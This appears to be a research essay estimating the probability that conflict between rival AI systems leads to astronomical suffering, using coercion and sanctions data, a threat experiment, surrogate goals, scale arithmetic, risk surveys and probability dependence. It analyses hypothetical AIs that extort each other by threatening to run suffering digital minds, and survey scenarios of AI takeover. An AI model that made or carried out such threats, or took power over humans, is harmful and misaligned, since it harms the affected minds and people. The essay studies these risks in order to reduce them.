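*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change the status quo and threatened military force if it didn't. The target complied in full in 87 cases, or 41%. Two studies that Sechser cites found that threats meant to stop a state from attacking another's ally or protégé succeeded more often, at rates of 50% and 59%.

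Threats succeeded 36% of the time when the challenger spent more on its armed forces than the target, and 60% of the time when the challenger spent less. Sechser suggests that a powerful challenger gives the target more reason to worry about its reputation and stand firm.

Sechser doesn't report how often states attacked after a refusal. *Coercion, Survival, and War*, a book about American coercion of much weaker states since the Second World War, gives a rough indication. The targets resisted in half the cases, and half of those disputes ended only through war. Some of this coercion went beyond verbal threats and already included limited force.

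Economic sanctions provide a larger sample. *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes 1,412 cases in which states threatened or imposed sanctions. In 262 of them, the target gave in at least partly or negotiated a settlement before any sanctions began. *Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) reports that 74.6% of the cases, or about 1,053, included a threat. About a quarter of the threats therefore succeeded without sanctions, and about 791 did not.

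Senders carried out about 486 of those 791 unsuccessful threats, or 61%. I calculated this by taking the 845 cases in which states imposed sanctions and subtracting the roughly 359 that involved no threat. The result is approximate because 388 cases were still going on or had an unknown outcome. Walentek and colleagues write that sanctions followed 60% of threats, but that figure is the share of all cases, with or without a threat, in which states imposed sanctions.

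Unlike Quarry's threat, sanctions can still work after they begin. Of the 576 cases that Morgan and colleagues count as successes on their broader definition, 314 succeeded only after the sender imposed sanctions. Military force can also achieve the original aim directly. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, and the United States and its allies drove it out. Some states even want the target to refuse. Austria made harsh demands of Serbia in 1914, hoping that a rejection would justify a war. These states gained, or expected to gain, something from carrying out their threats, so the rates probably overstate how often people carry out threats that have become pointless.

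But Quarry might also gain from carrying out its threat after a refusal. If it can stop the minds whenever it likes, it can start them and then offer to stop in exchange for the asteroids. This would resemble sanctions, with the suffering continuing while the two systems bargain.

Reputation also seems to matter in the sanctions data. Walentek and colleagues give each sender a score from 1 to 3 for how strongly it committed itself to past sanctions. Among 280 threats that never led to sanctions, each extra point roughly doubled the odds of success.

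### Anger in the laboratory

Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, tested whether people punish others when they gain nothing by it. In the experiment, 294 participants played 20 rounds in pairs, changing partners between rounds, and were paid in cash for one random round. The first player could share the money or grab more of it. After a grab, the second player could accept what was left or punish, which left both with nothing. In one version, sharing gave the first player $7 and the second $13, while an accepted grab gave them $17 and $3, so punishing a grab cost the second player $3.

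In half the sessions, the second player could send a message before the first player's final choice. Second players sent 709 threats to punish. First players defied 276 of them, or 39%, and second players carried out 119 of the defied threats, or 43%. After messages that contained no threat, they punished 18% of grabs in one form of the game and 23% in the other. In the simpler form with messages, second players punished half of all grabs when punishing cost them $1, but only a fifth when it cost $5.

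Dufwenberg and colleagues explain the results by anger at disappointed expectations. In their model, a second player values an outcome at

own money − θ × frustration × the other player's money

where θ is how much frustration makes that player want to hurt the other. A second player who expected $13 and can now get at most $3 has a frustration of 10. Accepting is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 and punishing is worth 0, so the player punishes if θ is above about 0.018. Someone who expected the grab feels no frustration and takes the $3. A threat can therefore make itself credible, because a person who expects it to work will be angry if it fails.

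The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. Second players punished 30% of grabs whether or not the session allowed messages, so perhaps many of those who made threats would have punished anyway. But when asked in advance how likely they were to punish a grab, second players answered about 45% on average in sessions with messages and 39% in those without.

### Why these rates don't transfer to AIs

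Historical records of threats leave out disputes in which no one made a threat. This helps explain a disagreement over 58 crises in which one state threatened to defend another. Huth and Russett judged that the threats had succeeded in 34 of them. Lebow and Stein accepted only 10 as genuine cases and counted at most two of those as successes. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, argues that we should expect Lebow and Stein's result if states choose their crises carefully.

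Imagine a country that everyone expects to defend its ally. Of 100 states that would like to attack the ally, 90 stay away. The ten that start a crisis are the most determined, and an explicit threat stops only two of them. The threat's recorded success rate is 20%, although the country deterred 92 of the 100 states. Lebow and Stein excluded crises with less credible threats, which left them with the more determined challengers.

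Execution rates have a similar problem, because targets prefer to refuse threats that look empty. Suppose half of all threateners would follow through and half are bluffing. If targets refuse 80% of the bluffs and 20% of the real threats, threateners carry out only 20% of the refused threats. If targets can't tell the difference, the rate is 50%. If they can always tell, they refuse only bluffs and the rate is zero. A group of AIs that are good at spotting each other's bluffs might therefore have a much lower execution rate than a group that is worse at it, even if both groups bluff equally often.

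Humans also have reasons to carry out threats that AIs may lack, and they can back down in situations where an AI might have bound itself not to. Political scientists often assume that voters punish a leader who makes empty threats. Sanctions also usually cost the sender little. In Walentek and colleagues' data, the expected cost to the sender averages 1.06 on a scale from 1 (minor) to 3 (severe). An AI without voters, anger or an audience might never carry out a refused threat, while one that had irrevocably bound itself to do so always would. The human rates of 43% and 61% show that people often follow through at some loss to themselves, but an AI's rate could be close to 0% or 100%.

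### Surrogate goals

Lowering the execution rate is one way to prevent the suffering. Surrogate goals are meant to prevent it by changing what happens when a threatener follows through. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes them as a "honeypot" that draws threats away from what an agent really cares about.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that Haven refuses a threat of suffering and Quarry carries it out. If a surrogate goal of preventing wasted computer time diverts 90% of such threats and changes nothing else, the chance of deliberately created suffering falls to 0.2%.

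Quarry has little reason to object to the surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a policy of never giving in harms the threatener, whereas a surrogate goal leaves its chances of success unchanged. Haven's designers also don't have to predict whether Quarry will make a threat, as they would if they offered it a fixed payment to leave Haven alone. The surrogate goal could also satisfy a threatener that wants to impress an audience, since wasting an asteroid's worth of hardware shows that it will give up resources to keep its word.

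For this to work, Haven must treat the harmless threat as seriously as the real one. Oesterheld and colleagues worry that a language model might be less likely to give in if it knows that nobody would be hurt. Their three-prompt method addresses this by having the model decide in a fresh context, where it sees the translated threat but no mention of surrogate goals. Haven would also have to keep the surrogate goal from affecting its other behaviour, or it might use up asteroids preventing waste that nobody had threatened.

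The strength of the surrogate goal is hard to set, partly because of private information. According to Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, each side usually doesn't know exactly how attractive different threats are to the other. If Haven cares too little about wasted computing, Quarry will still threaten suffering, but if Haven cares too much, it gives Quarry a more powerful threat than before and may lose more asteroids.

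A surrogate goal won't divert the threat if Haven adopts it after Quarry has bound itself to create suffering. It also won't satisfy a vengeful Quarry, which wants Haven to suffer a real loss and would gain nothing from wasting its own computers.

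## Reaching astronomical scale

Quarry could carry out its threat by running a thousand minds for an hour. That would be terrible for those minds, but it would not be an s-risk. The sixth step requires the suffering to be astronomical, and its probability depends heavily on the threshold we choose.

### Comparing with the past or the future

The lower threshold is all the suffering in Earth's history. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) uses this threshold and defines two stricter grades. In a net suffering outcome, at some point in time, more people are living mostly miserable lives than mostly happy ones. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, of all the people who will ever live, more have mostly miserable lives than mostly happy ones.

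The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) instead requires suffering that is significant relative to the suffering we should expect in the future, counting only what we can influence. In its example, an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings (1 followed by 25 zeros) in a future that already has 10³⁵ happy ones counts as an s-risk, even though only one being in ten billion is unhappy. The threshold rises with the amount of suffering we expect, so someone who expects factory farming to spread across the galaxies should set a higher bar for AI conflict than someone who expects an almost painless future.

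DiGiovanni's comparison with the long-term future as a whole can be a much harder test to meet, because the future may contain far more life than suffering.

### A worked example

The amount of suffering that an executed threat causes is a product of four quantities:

suffering = resources available × share devoted to the threat × duration × suffering per unit of resources

Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. Ten million galaxies with 100 billion stars each would contain 10¹⁸ stars. Suppose that Quarry and Haven have spread across all of them, and that Quarry devotes one billionth of the stars to an executed threat for 1,000 years. If one mind in agony for a year counts as one year of suffering, the total is

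10¹⁸ stars × 10⁻⁹ × 1,000 years × 10²⁵ minds per star = 10³⁷ years of suffering

A generous assumption is that Earth's history contains 10²⁸ years of suffering, equivalent to ten billion billion animals in constant agony for a billion years. Anyone who doubts that insects can suffer would choose a far lower figure. On that assumption, Quarry's threat causes a billion times as much suffering as Earth's whole history. But if the same stars could support 10²⁵ minds each for ten billion years, the future could contain 10⁵³ years of life, and the suffering from the threat would make up one part in ten million billion of it.

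The table compares this case with a smaller and a larger one.

| | 1% of the Sun's output for 1,000 years | One billionth of 10¹⁸ stars for 1,000 years | 1% of 10¹⁸ stars for 10 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of suffering | 10²⁶ | 10³⁷ | 10⁵¹ |
| Compared with Earth's history | 1% of it | A billion times as much | 10²³ times as much |
| Share of all life in the future | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 1% |

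To turn this into a probability, we need to know how the sizes of executed threats are distributed. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021), Baumann suggests modelling total future suffering as a product of many independent factors, such as how far actors cooperate and which values they hold. This product tends towards a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the total follows a bell curve.

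Suppose the suffering caused by executed threats follows a curve like this, with a median of 10³³ years and a standard deviation of eight powers of ten. About 73% of executed threats would exceed all the suffering in Earth's history, but fewer than 2% would reach a thousandth of all future life. If the first five steps together had a 1% probability, the probability of the whole pathway would be about 0.7% by the first standard and 0.02% by the second.

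The spread in this example may be too wide. Baumann isn't sure that expected suffering varies by more than about six powers of ten between plausible states of the world. With the same median and a standard deviation of only two powers of ten, over 99% of executed threats would pass the lower threshold and practically none would pass the higher one. The sixth step would then depend almost entirely on the choice of definition.

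### How a small share could ruin the future

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, show in a footnote how executed threats could cancel most of the future's value while using few of its resources. Their arithmetic fits a simple formula:

value = (1 − f) × g − f × w

Here f is the share of all future resources that goes to executed threats. The weight w is how bad the worst use of some resources is, compared with how good their best use would be. The last term, g, is how well everyone uses the remaining resources, on a scale where 1 is the best possible.

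If f is 1%, g is 1 and bads weigh the same as goods, the future is worth 0.98, a loss of only two percentage points. If bads weigh 100 times as much, the future has a negative value of −0.01. The weight could be high because suffering matters more than happiness, or because the same resources can produce far more suffering than happiness.

MacAskill himself estimates that suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight, which would leave a value between 0.95 and 0.89. But this assumes that everyone uses the other 99% of resources perfectly. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill guesses that the future, if we survive, will on average be only 5–10% as good as it could be. If g is 0.1, spending 1% of resources on worst-case threats would destroy about 40% of the future's value at a weight of 4, and all of it at a weight of 10.

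Other views put a ceiling on how good the future can be, so happy lives add nothing once there are enough of them. Some of these views subtract suffering from happiness before applying the ceiling. Extra happiness could then make up for a few executed threats, unless bads weigh very heavily. If a view counts happiness and suffering separately, extra happiness can't make up for the threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a future with such threats to be worth at most nothing on these views if there is also a floor at least as deep as the ceiling is high. They expect it to be worse than nothing if the floor is much deeper or there is none.

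These conclusions apply if executed threats take up a small but meaningful share of resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill give no probability that they will. Baumann thinks it very unlikely that anyone will carry out large-scale threats, which is compatible with the argument about value.

A small share of resources is also different from a small chance of execution. If the rest of the future goes perfectly, the expected loss is

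probability × f × (1 + w)

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that executed threats take 1% of resources, and bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the expected loss is about a tenth of a percentage point of the future's value. Bads would have to weigh about 50,000 times as much as goods for the expected loss to reach half of that value. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that even small risks of executed threats can easily eat into the future's expected value. This is true of moderately small risks if bads get a very high weight, but a tiny risk is decisive only if the weight is extreme.

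On most of these views, the one-billionth threat in the worked example would barely reduce the value of the future. It uses so few stars, for so little of the available time, that even a weight of 100 makes almost no difference. An event can therefore be incomparably worse than everything that has happened on Earth and still reduce that value only slightly.

### Why an execution might stay small

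Quarry can't use the same star for both punishing Haven and its mathematical search, so it has a reason to threaten no more punishment than it needs to, and to carry out even less once Haven has refused. But this protects much better against reaching the higher threshold than the lower one. Giving up 1% of its stars forever would be a serious loss to Quarry, whereas giving up one billionth of them for 1,000 years would be almost no loss.

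The same is true of partial execution. If Quarry carried out 1% of the threat in the worked example to show that it was serious, it would still cause ten million times as much suffering as there has been in Earth's history.

The execution of a threat might also end early. If Quarry runs the minds to make Haven meet its demand, it can stop when Haven does so, and it has no reason to continue if Haven ceases to exist. Stopping after ten years instead of 1,000 would cut the suffering by a factor of 100. If Quarry is instead punishing Haven to impress other targets, it might continue for longer, but only while there are still targets to impress.

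Far fewer resources are available in conflicts that happen before anyone settles other stars. In the table's smallest case, the threatener uses 1% of the Sun's output for 1,000 years and causes a hundredth as much suffering as Earth's history contains. In the original story, Quarry passed the lower threshold from inside the solar system. To do that, it would need more hardware or more time than in this case, or minds that suffer far more intensely than ordinary animals. It would also pass if most of Earth's smaller animals don't suffer.

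Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly imagine groups bargaining before widespread space settlement, when they would be trading claims to resources that nobody has reached yet. If a group can promise its share of a distant galaxy, it may also be able to bind its descendants there to carry out a threat. Even an early conflict could therefore cause a great deal of suffering much later.

### Why it might grow

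Automation could change duration more than any other factor. A human punisher has to keep choosing to punish, and may die or lose interest. An automated commitment with no end date could run for as long as its hardware lasts. If the punishment in the worked example lasted ten billion years instead of 1,000, it would cause ten million times as much suffering.

Such arrangements could plausibly last. DiGiovanni argues that AIs will have strong incentives to keep their goals stable, because an AI judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has. MacAskill considers it fairly likely that developments within our lifetimes will have extremely persistent effects, and he counts institutions enforced by advanced AI among those developments. An institution that can enforce a peace treaty for a billion years could presumably also enforce a punishment for that long.

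If digital minds take few resources to create, the same resources could produce more suffering, though total suffering wouldn't necessarily increase. DiGiovanni cites arguments that digital minds will be more efficient to create than biological ones, and software is easy to copy. But if Quarry wants ten asteroids, it only has to threaten enough suffering to make Haven prefer to hand them over. If each mind needed a thousandth as much hardware, Quarry could make the same threat with a thousandth as much hardware. Threats would then become more common but not larger. They would become larger if Quarry committed a fixed amount of hardware regardless of how many minds it could run, or if it demanded galaxies instead of asteroids.

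This link between cost and share also means the four quantities in the scale formula are not independent. Estimating each one separately and combining the highest estimates could greatly exaggerate the result.

Finally, someone might intervene. DiGiovanni notes that an AI that wanted to cause an s-risk would need enough power to avoid interference. Haven has the strongest motive to interfere, but the pathway's first step assumes that it can't easily get past Quarry's defences. DiGiovanni also expects the vast distances between civilisations to limit their ability to coordinate, which would make a joint response harder. If Quarry ran the minds 5,000 light-years from its nearest neighbour, they would suffer for at least 5,000 years before that neighbour could find out.

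### Frequent small executions and rare enormous ones

A yes-or-no sixth step counts all executed threats above the threshold equally, however much suffering they cause. In one forecast, 10% of futures might contain an executed threat that causes 10³⁰ years of suffering. In another, only 0.1% of futures contain one, but it causes 10⁴⁰ years. With the threshold at 10²⁸ years, the probability of s-risk is 100 times as high in the first forecast as in the second, although the second contains 100 million times as much expected suffering. If we raise the threshold to 10³⁵ years, the probability in the first forecast drops to zero, while in the second it stays at 0.1%.

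Small executions can also add up. If a thousand of them each caused a tenth as much suffering as Earth's history has contained, they would together cause 100 times as much as that history, but a forecaster who judged them one at a time would count no s-risks.

*Beyond Existential Risk* makes a parallel argument about extinction and other permanent disasters. It argues that focusing only on preventing them would be justified if likely futures were either extremely good or comparatively worthless, but that the arguments for such a sharp division are inadequate. Similarly, treating the final step as a yes-or-no question would lose little information if executed threats were all either negligible or about equally enormous.

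Baumann cites research in which war deaths follow a Pareto distribution, with many small wars and a few vastly larger ones. If executed threats followed the same pattern, the probability that any threat is executed would be a poor guide to the probability that a huge one is. Making conflict worse can also make it rarer, so the two probabilities could even move in opposite directions.

Forecasters can first estimate the probability that someone carries out a threat, and then the chances that the resulting suffering exceeds each of several amounts. They would still need to say where the suffering comes from. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* points out that even if a few catastrophes are far larger than the rest, a single source need not account for most expected suffering. Forecasters therefore can't use an estimate for the worst futures as a whole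 as an estimate for the worst executed threats.

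## Published probabilities and what they imply

No one has published a probability for the conflict pathway as the six steps define it. A few people have guessed the probability of s-risks of all kinds, usually in online discussions and by comparison with human extinction. Surveys have also covered AI catastrophes that might overlap with the pathway. One informal guess comes fairly close to covering all six steps because it links s-risk to the existence of several powerful AIs.

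### Why so few numbers exist

A commenter replying to the online forum question *are there cause priortizations estimates for s risks* wrote that there were no estimates, "at least not public ones". The commenter added that the Center on Long-Term Risk's reasons for ranking conflict between AGIs as the most concerning s-risk may be hard to follow from its posts alone. Some of that reasoning is probably shared only in conversation.

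Forethought says little has been written about threats because learning about them can make them more likely. The same concern may discourage people from publishing probabilities. A percentage alone would hardly help anyone make a threat, but readers would want to know the reasoning behind it, and that reasoning might show which threats work best and on whom.

Aird (2020) collected dozens of estimates of extinction and similar disasters. The May 2020 version covers AI, pandemics, nuclear war, nanotechnology and exploding stars, but has no entry for astronomical suffering or for conflict between AIs. *Database of existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020), also by Aird, gives several reasons to distrust the estimates that do exist. Humans have never gone extinct, so there is no direct evidence. Many estimates are quick guesses, it is often unclear what event they cover, and the people who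 make them tend to be unusually worried about the risk. Readers may also rely too heavily on the few figures they have seen. People were still citing an informal 2008 survey of extinction risk twelve years later, though it apparently had only 13 participants. All these problems are at least as bad for s-risks.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that the probability of an s-risk is too high to ignore, even though nobody can calculate it precisely, partly because some routes to an s-risk may depend on technologies that don't exist yet. It describes any cut-off for ignoring a risk, such as one in a million or one in a trillion, as somewhat arbitrary, so its conclusion is compatible with a very wide range of probabilities.

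### Guesses about s-risks of every kind

In the 2017 discussion about civilisations that hate suffering, one participant argued that an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than an existential risk (a risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) without being a million times less likely. Christiano doubted that s-risks were a million times worse. He guessed that their probability was "~100x lower" and that the available ways to reduce them were perhaps ten times less effective. On those figures, work on s-risks does more good than work on existential risks only if s-risks are more than 1,000 times as bad.

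Christiano didn't derive the figure, set a time limit or say how likely existential risks are, so the probability of an s-risk it implies depends heavily on which estimate of existential risk we use. In Aird's collection, estimates of existential catastrophe from AI range from 0.05%, which James Fodor gave for one route over 100 years, to Buck Shlegeris's 50%. A hundredth of those figures is 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 200. Christiano said in 2019 that the risk of failing to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, but he called such numbers "very made up" and said they would be different if someone asked again. If we treat that 10% as the probability of an existential catastrophe, the implied probability of an s-risk is 0.1%.

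An s-risk can occur without an existential catastrophe, as in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example of a mostly happy future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings. A ratio of 1 in 100 therefore doesn't mean that one existential catastrophe in a hundred involves astronomical suffering.

Dawn Drescher, who has written about why few people work on s-risks, reports hearing the objection that s-risks are not a priority because they are a tenth as likely as extinction. This ratio is ten times Christiano's, though it compares s-risks with extinction alone, which is less likely than existential catastrophe as a whole. DiGiovanni gives no ratio and claims only that the *worst* s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. Someone could agree and still think that smaller s-risks are fairly likely.

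The answer can depend entirely on how "astronomical suffering" is defined. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, thinks space colonisation is more likely to increase total suffering than to decrease it. In an online exchange, one participant gave a 99% chance that colonisation would lead to more suffering than exists now, but only a 1% chance that it would produce more suffering than happiness. Another put the second probability at slightly under 50%. The first participant could therefore call astronomical suffering nearly certain or very unlikely, depending on the definition.

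Some low estimates may also reflect doubts about a route to astronomical suffering other than AI conflict. In another online discussion, a participant said that people commonly consider s-risks very unlikely compared with either extinction or successful alignment. The participant traced this attitude to a time when people mostly imagined an AI single-mindedly pursuing one goal, so the obvious way to get an s-risk was to reverse that goal by accident. The probability of such a near miss in alignment is very weak evidence of how likely threats between AIs are.

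The most specific number for a near miss comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the *AI 2027* scenario. DiGiovanni describes a bug at OpenAI, reported in 2019, that made a language model maximise the outputs people rated poorly instead of minimising them. In an online discussion of whether a similar bug could cause a far larger disaster, Kokotajlo said he would probably have estimated the chance earlier at 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten. He had since lowered that tenfold, to about 1 in 30,000, because of arguments that people would notice the problem in time.

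Another participant gave a probability of under one in a million that such a bug would kill everyone before anyone noticed, at least for an AI that starts out knowing nothing. This participant was reluctant to use smaller probabilities for anything, and would also give one in a million to a stranger's claim to be God. Very small numbers in these discussions can therefore express disbelief rather than a measured probability. Kokotajlo's figure is better supported, but it can't serve as an estimate for the conflict pathway, which doesn't require any AI to have its goals reversed.

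### A guess about worlds with several AIs

Drescher also made what may be the closest thing to an estimate of the whole pathway, a "wild guess" that an s-risk is about a tenth as likely as several powerful AIs emerging at around the same time. Drescher worries less about a single dominant AI, because humans would be too weak to oppose it much. The guess is therefore mainly about conflict, though it could include suffering that a war causes without anyone making a threat.

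If we apply it to the conflict pathway, the last five steps together have a 10% probability once the first has happened, so they must average about 63% each. That is demanding because, if the target judges the threatener correctly, there is at most a 25% chance that the target refuses and the threatener then carries out the threat. The other three steps (a target that cares, the choice of suffering as the threat, and astronomical scale) would then have to average at least 74%.

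An average of 74% seems high, mainly because an AI could trade, steal or use ordinary threats instead of making this kind of threat. That average would be easier to defend if AIs often misjudged each other or made many separate threats. Drescher's guess may also include other kinds of suffering caused by war, which would leave less than 10% for executed threats.

### Surveys of AI catastrophes

Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked AI safety and governance researchers which scenario would be to blame if AI caused an existential catastrophe. They sent the survey to 135 people in August 2020 and received 75 responses. The five scenarios were:

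- a single hostile AI that takes over the world
- several AIs that learn to seek influence and eventually push humans aside
- AIs that pursue goals which are easy to measure but are not what people want
- a war between humans that AI makes possible or worse
- deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war

The median probability for each was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%.

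The war scenario doesn't cover the conflict pathway, because it requires humans to cause the catastrophe deliberately, for example with nuclear weapons. An s-risk from a threat between AIs would most naturally belong under "other scenarios". But the 20% isn't an upper limit on the probability of such an s-risk, since AIs could also threaten each other after a takeover that the researchers had counted under another scenario.

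The survey is more useful for the first step. Researchers gave similar medians to a takeover by one AI and to one by several, which suggests that they didn't expect nearly all AI catastrophes to leave a single AI in control. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives existential catastrophes a total probability of 58%. If half of these left several independent AIs, they would contribute 29 percentage points to the first step. However, the survey's multiple-AI scenario doesn't specify whether the AIs remain rivals afterwards, and the answers varied widely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. Respondents' median self-rated confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

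More recent surveys cover the overall danger. In February 2026, the organisers of a small conference for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, ranging from 5% to 95%. The respondents were self-selected and already worked on these risks. They also interpreted the question in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely and might not make the future bad.

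The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that defined its events more precisely. Forecasters gave the probability that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of all people die within five years. The median expert put this at 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. For 2050, the median estimates were 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress, compared with 62% for a smaller event in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage.

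These surveys cover deaths and human loss of control, neither of which the conflict pathway requires. Quarry could carry out its threat against digital minds without harming any humans, but an AI that killed everyone might leave no target. The two 2026 surveys also stop at 2100, while AIs could make threats thousands of years later.

### Working backwards

Combining the survey figures with the ratios shows what they would require of the six steps. Suppose that the chance of extinction or disempowerment is 25%, the median from the February survey. If s-risks are a hundredth as likely, their probability is 0.25%. If the conflict pathway accounted for all of them, the average probability per step would be the sixth root of the total:

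0.0025^(1/6) ≈ 0.37, or 37%

If s-risks are a tenth as likely as extinction or disempowerment, the total probability is 2.5% and the average conditional probability of the six steps is about 54%. This average is the probability each step would have if all six were equal.

Both calculations assume that every s-risk comes from conflict, and the second also applies a ratio meant for extinction to a broader event. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that about a quarter of AI takeovers would lead to extinction. If that fraction applied to the whole 25%, the chance of extinction would be about 6%. The table shows how these choices change the result.

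| Starting probability | Ratio of s-risk to it | Share of s-risk from the conflict pathway | Probability of the pathway | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (extinction or disempowerment) | 1 in 100 | All | 0.25% | 37% |
| 25% (extinction or disempowerment) | 1 in 10 | All | 2.5% | 54% |
| 25% (extinction or disempowerment) | 1 in 100 | A tenth | 0.025% | 25% |
| 6.25% (extinction only) | 1 in 10 | All | 0.6% | 43% |
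| 5% (lowest answer in the February survey) | 1 in 100 | All | 0.05% | 28% |
| 95% (highest answer in the February survey) | 1 in 10 | All | 9.5% | 68% |

The largest total in the table is 380 times the smallest, but the averages differ by less than a factor of three. Someone can therefore find averages of 25% and 68% equally reasonable without realizing how much the choice affects the total. A forecaster who can't decide whether a typical step has a probability of 30% or 60% is uncertain about the total by a factor of 64.

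An average also doesn't show which steps are doubtful. If the first two steps each had an 80% probability, the other four would need to average 25% to reach a total of 0.25%, and 44% to reach 2.5%. A product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor, so anyone who thinks AIs would carry out only 1% of refused threats has to reject a total of 2.5%. That person could still accept 0.25%, but only if the other five steps averaged about 76%.

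These totals don't estimate the pathway's probability, because they combine a 2026 survey of one group with ratios that other people guessed separately, for different events and without a common time limit. The ratios also cover s-risks from every cause. Christiano and Drescher did not reach their figures by estimating the six steps, so the averages aren't evidence that any step's probability is near 37% or 54%. The averages are mainly useful for checking consistency. Someone who favours 2.5% should be able to give six conditional probabilities that multiply to it, and someone who puts the pathway at one in a million should be able to say which steps are far below 37%.

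### The evidence for each step

The available numbers for individual steps come mostly from nations, people and today's language models.

| Step | Closest published number | Reasons for a high value | Reasons for a low value | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Several AI systems hold comparable power | 25% for a world in which no nation has a decisive advantage, though the nations may share one AI | Leading developers are months apart, and weaker powers may have secure deterrents | A lead of a few months may be enough to disarm every rival | How long attack and defence would take for superintelligent systems |
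| 2. At least one cares about suffering | None | One AI is enough, or one owner whom an AI obeys | If alignment fails completely, perhaps nobody who cares will survive | Whether anyone will align a powerful AI, and whether its concern will extend to digital minds |
| 3. A rival threatens to create suffering | None | Suffering may take few resources to create and matter enormously to the target | Trade may pay better, and other agents may punish extortion | How many resources it takes to create suffering, compared with what a target would give up to prevent it |
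| 4. Bargaining fails | Language models trading as buyer and seller failed to agree 1.1% of the time; states fully met 41% of military demands | AIs may commit before they can inspect each other | AIs may be able to prove their intentions and make binding agreements, and threateners prefer targets likely to give in | Whether AIs will learn about each other before they commit |
| 5. The threatener carries out the threat | 43% of defied threats in a laboratory game; about 61% of unsuccessful sanctions threats | Binding commitments, reputation and vengefulness | Punishment after a refusal uses up resources and may gain nothing | Whether AIs will bind themselves irrevocably, and how well targets can spot a bluff |
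| 6. The suffering is astronomical | None | Automated punishment could last for billions of years, and a tiny share of a galactic civilisation's resources could exceed all past suffering | The threatener may stop early, and a conflict within the solar system has far fewer resources available | Which threshold applies, and how the sizes of executed threats are distributed |

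## Dependence between the steps

The probability that all six steps happen depends on how likely each step is and on whether the steps tend to happen in the same futures. A forecaster could therefore estimate the overall probability of each step accurately and still get the total badly wrong. For example, if bargaining fails mostly in futures where no AI cares about suffering, then failed bargaining and AIs that care about suffering could both be common but rarely occur together.

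A refusal can't happen without a threat, so in this section the probability of a later step in a given future is the probability that it would happen there if the earlier steps had. For example, a threatener in a peaceful future might have a 20% chance of carrying out a refused threat, even if nobody there ever makes a threat. Averaging each step's probability over all futures gives one overall figure per step, and the independence shortcut multiplies these figures.

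### Covariance and the range of possible totals

For two steps, the exact rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the steps happen together more often than they would if they were independent, and negative if less often. Two steps with a 50% chance each will both happen 25% of the time if they are independent, 34% of the time if their covariance is 0.09, and 9% of the time if it is −0.16.

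Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a guide for risk analysts, describe a formula that amounts to

covariance = r × √(a × (1 − a) × b × (1 − b))

Here a and b are the probabilities of the two steps, and r is their correlation, which is 0 if the steps are independent and 1 if they always happen together. A correlation of 0.2 between two steps at 50% raises their joint probability from 25% to 30%. If each step has a 1% probability, the same correlation raises the joint probability from 0.01% to about 0.21%, a factor of about 21. A weak correlation between unlikely steps can therefore raise an estimate by a larger factor than a strong correlation between likely ones. Ferson and colleagues say it is a common myth in their field that analysts can safely ignore small correlations.

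For any number of steps, the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, give the lowest and highest joint probabilities that the individual figures allow. For n steps with probabilities a₁ to aₙ, they are

lowest = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ − (n − 1), or 0 if this is negative

highest = the smallest of a₁ to aₙ

If six steps each have a probability of 50%, the probability that all six happen can be anywhere from 0 to 50%. It is 50% if all six happen in the same half of futures, and 0 if any two of them never happen together. If the steps are independent, it is 1.6%, close to the bottom of the range. At 90% each, the range is 40% to 90%, so the bounds are much more informative when every step is likely.

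Knowing the direction of the dependence narrows the range. Two steps at 50% each have a joint probability of 25–50% if they can only be positively dependent, and 0–25% if they can only be negatively dependent. With three or more steps, even exact joint probabilities for every pair don't determine the probability of all the steps together. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, let A be heads on the first, B heads on the second, and C both coins landing the same way. Each pair of these events is independent, but all three happen together 25% of the time, rather than the 12.5% expected if all three were independent. If C is instead the coins landing differently, each pair is still independent, but all three never happen together.

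Ferson and colleagues argue that having no evidence about how steps are related is not a reason to assume they are independent.

### Orderly and disorderly worlds

Suppose that half of all possible worlds are disorderly, and that every step has an 80% probability there. The other half are orderly, and every step has a 20% probability. Within each kind of world, the steps are independent. Each step averages 50%, but the joint probability is

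0.5 × 0.8⁶ + 0.5 × 0.2⁶ ≈ 13%
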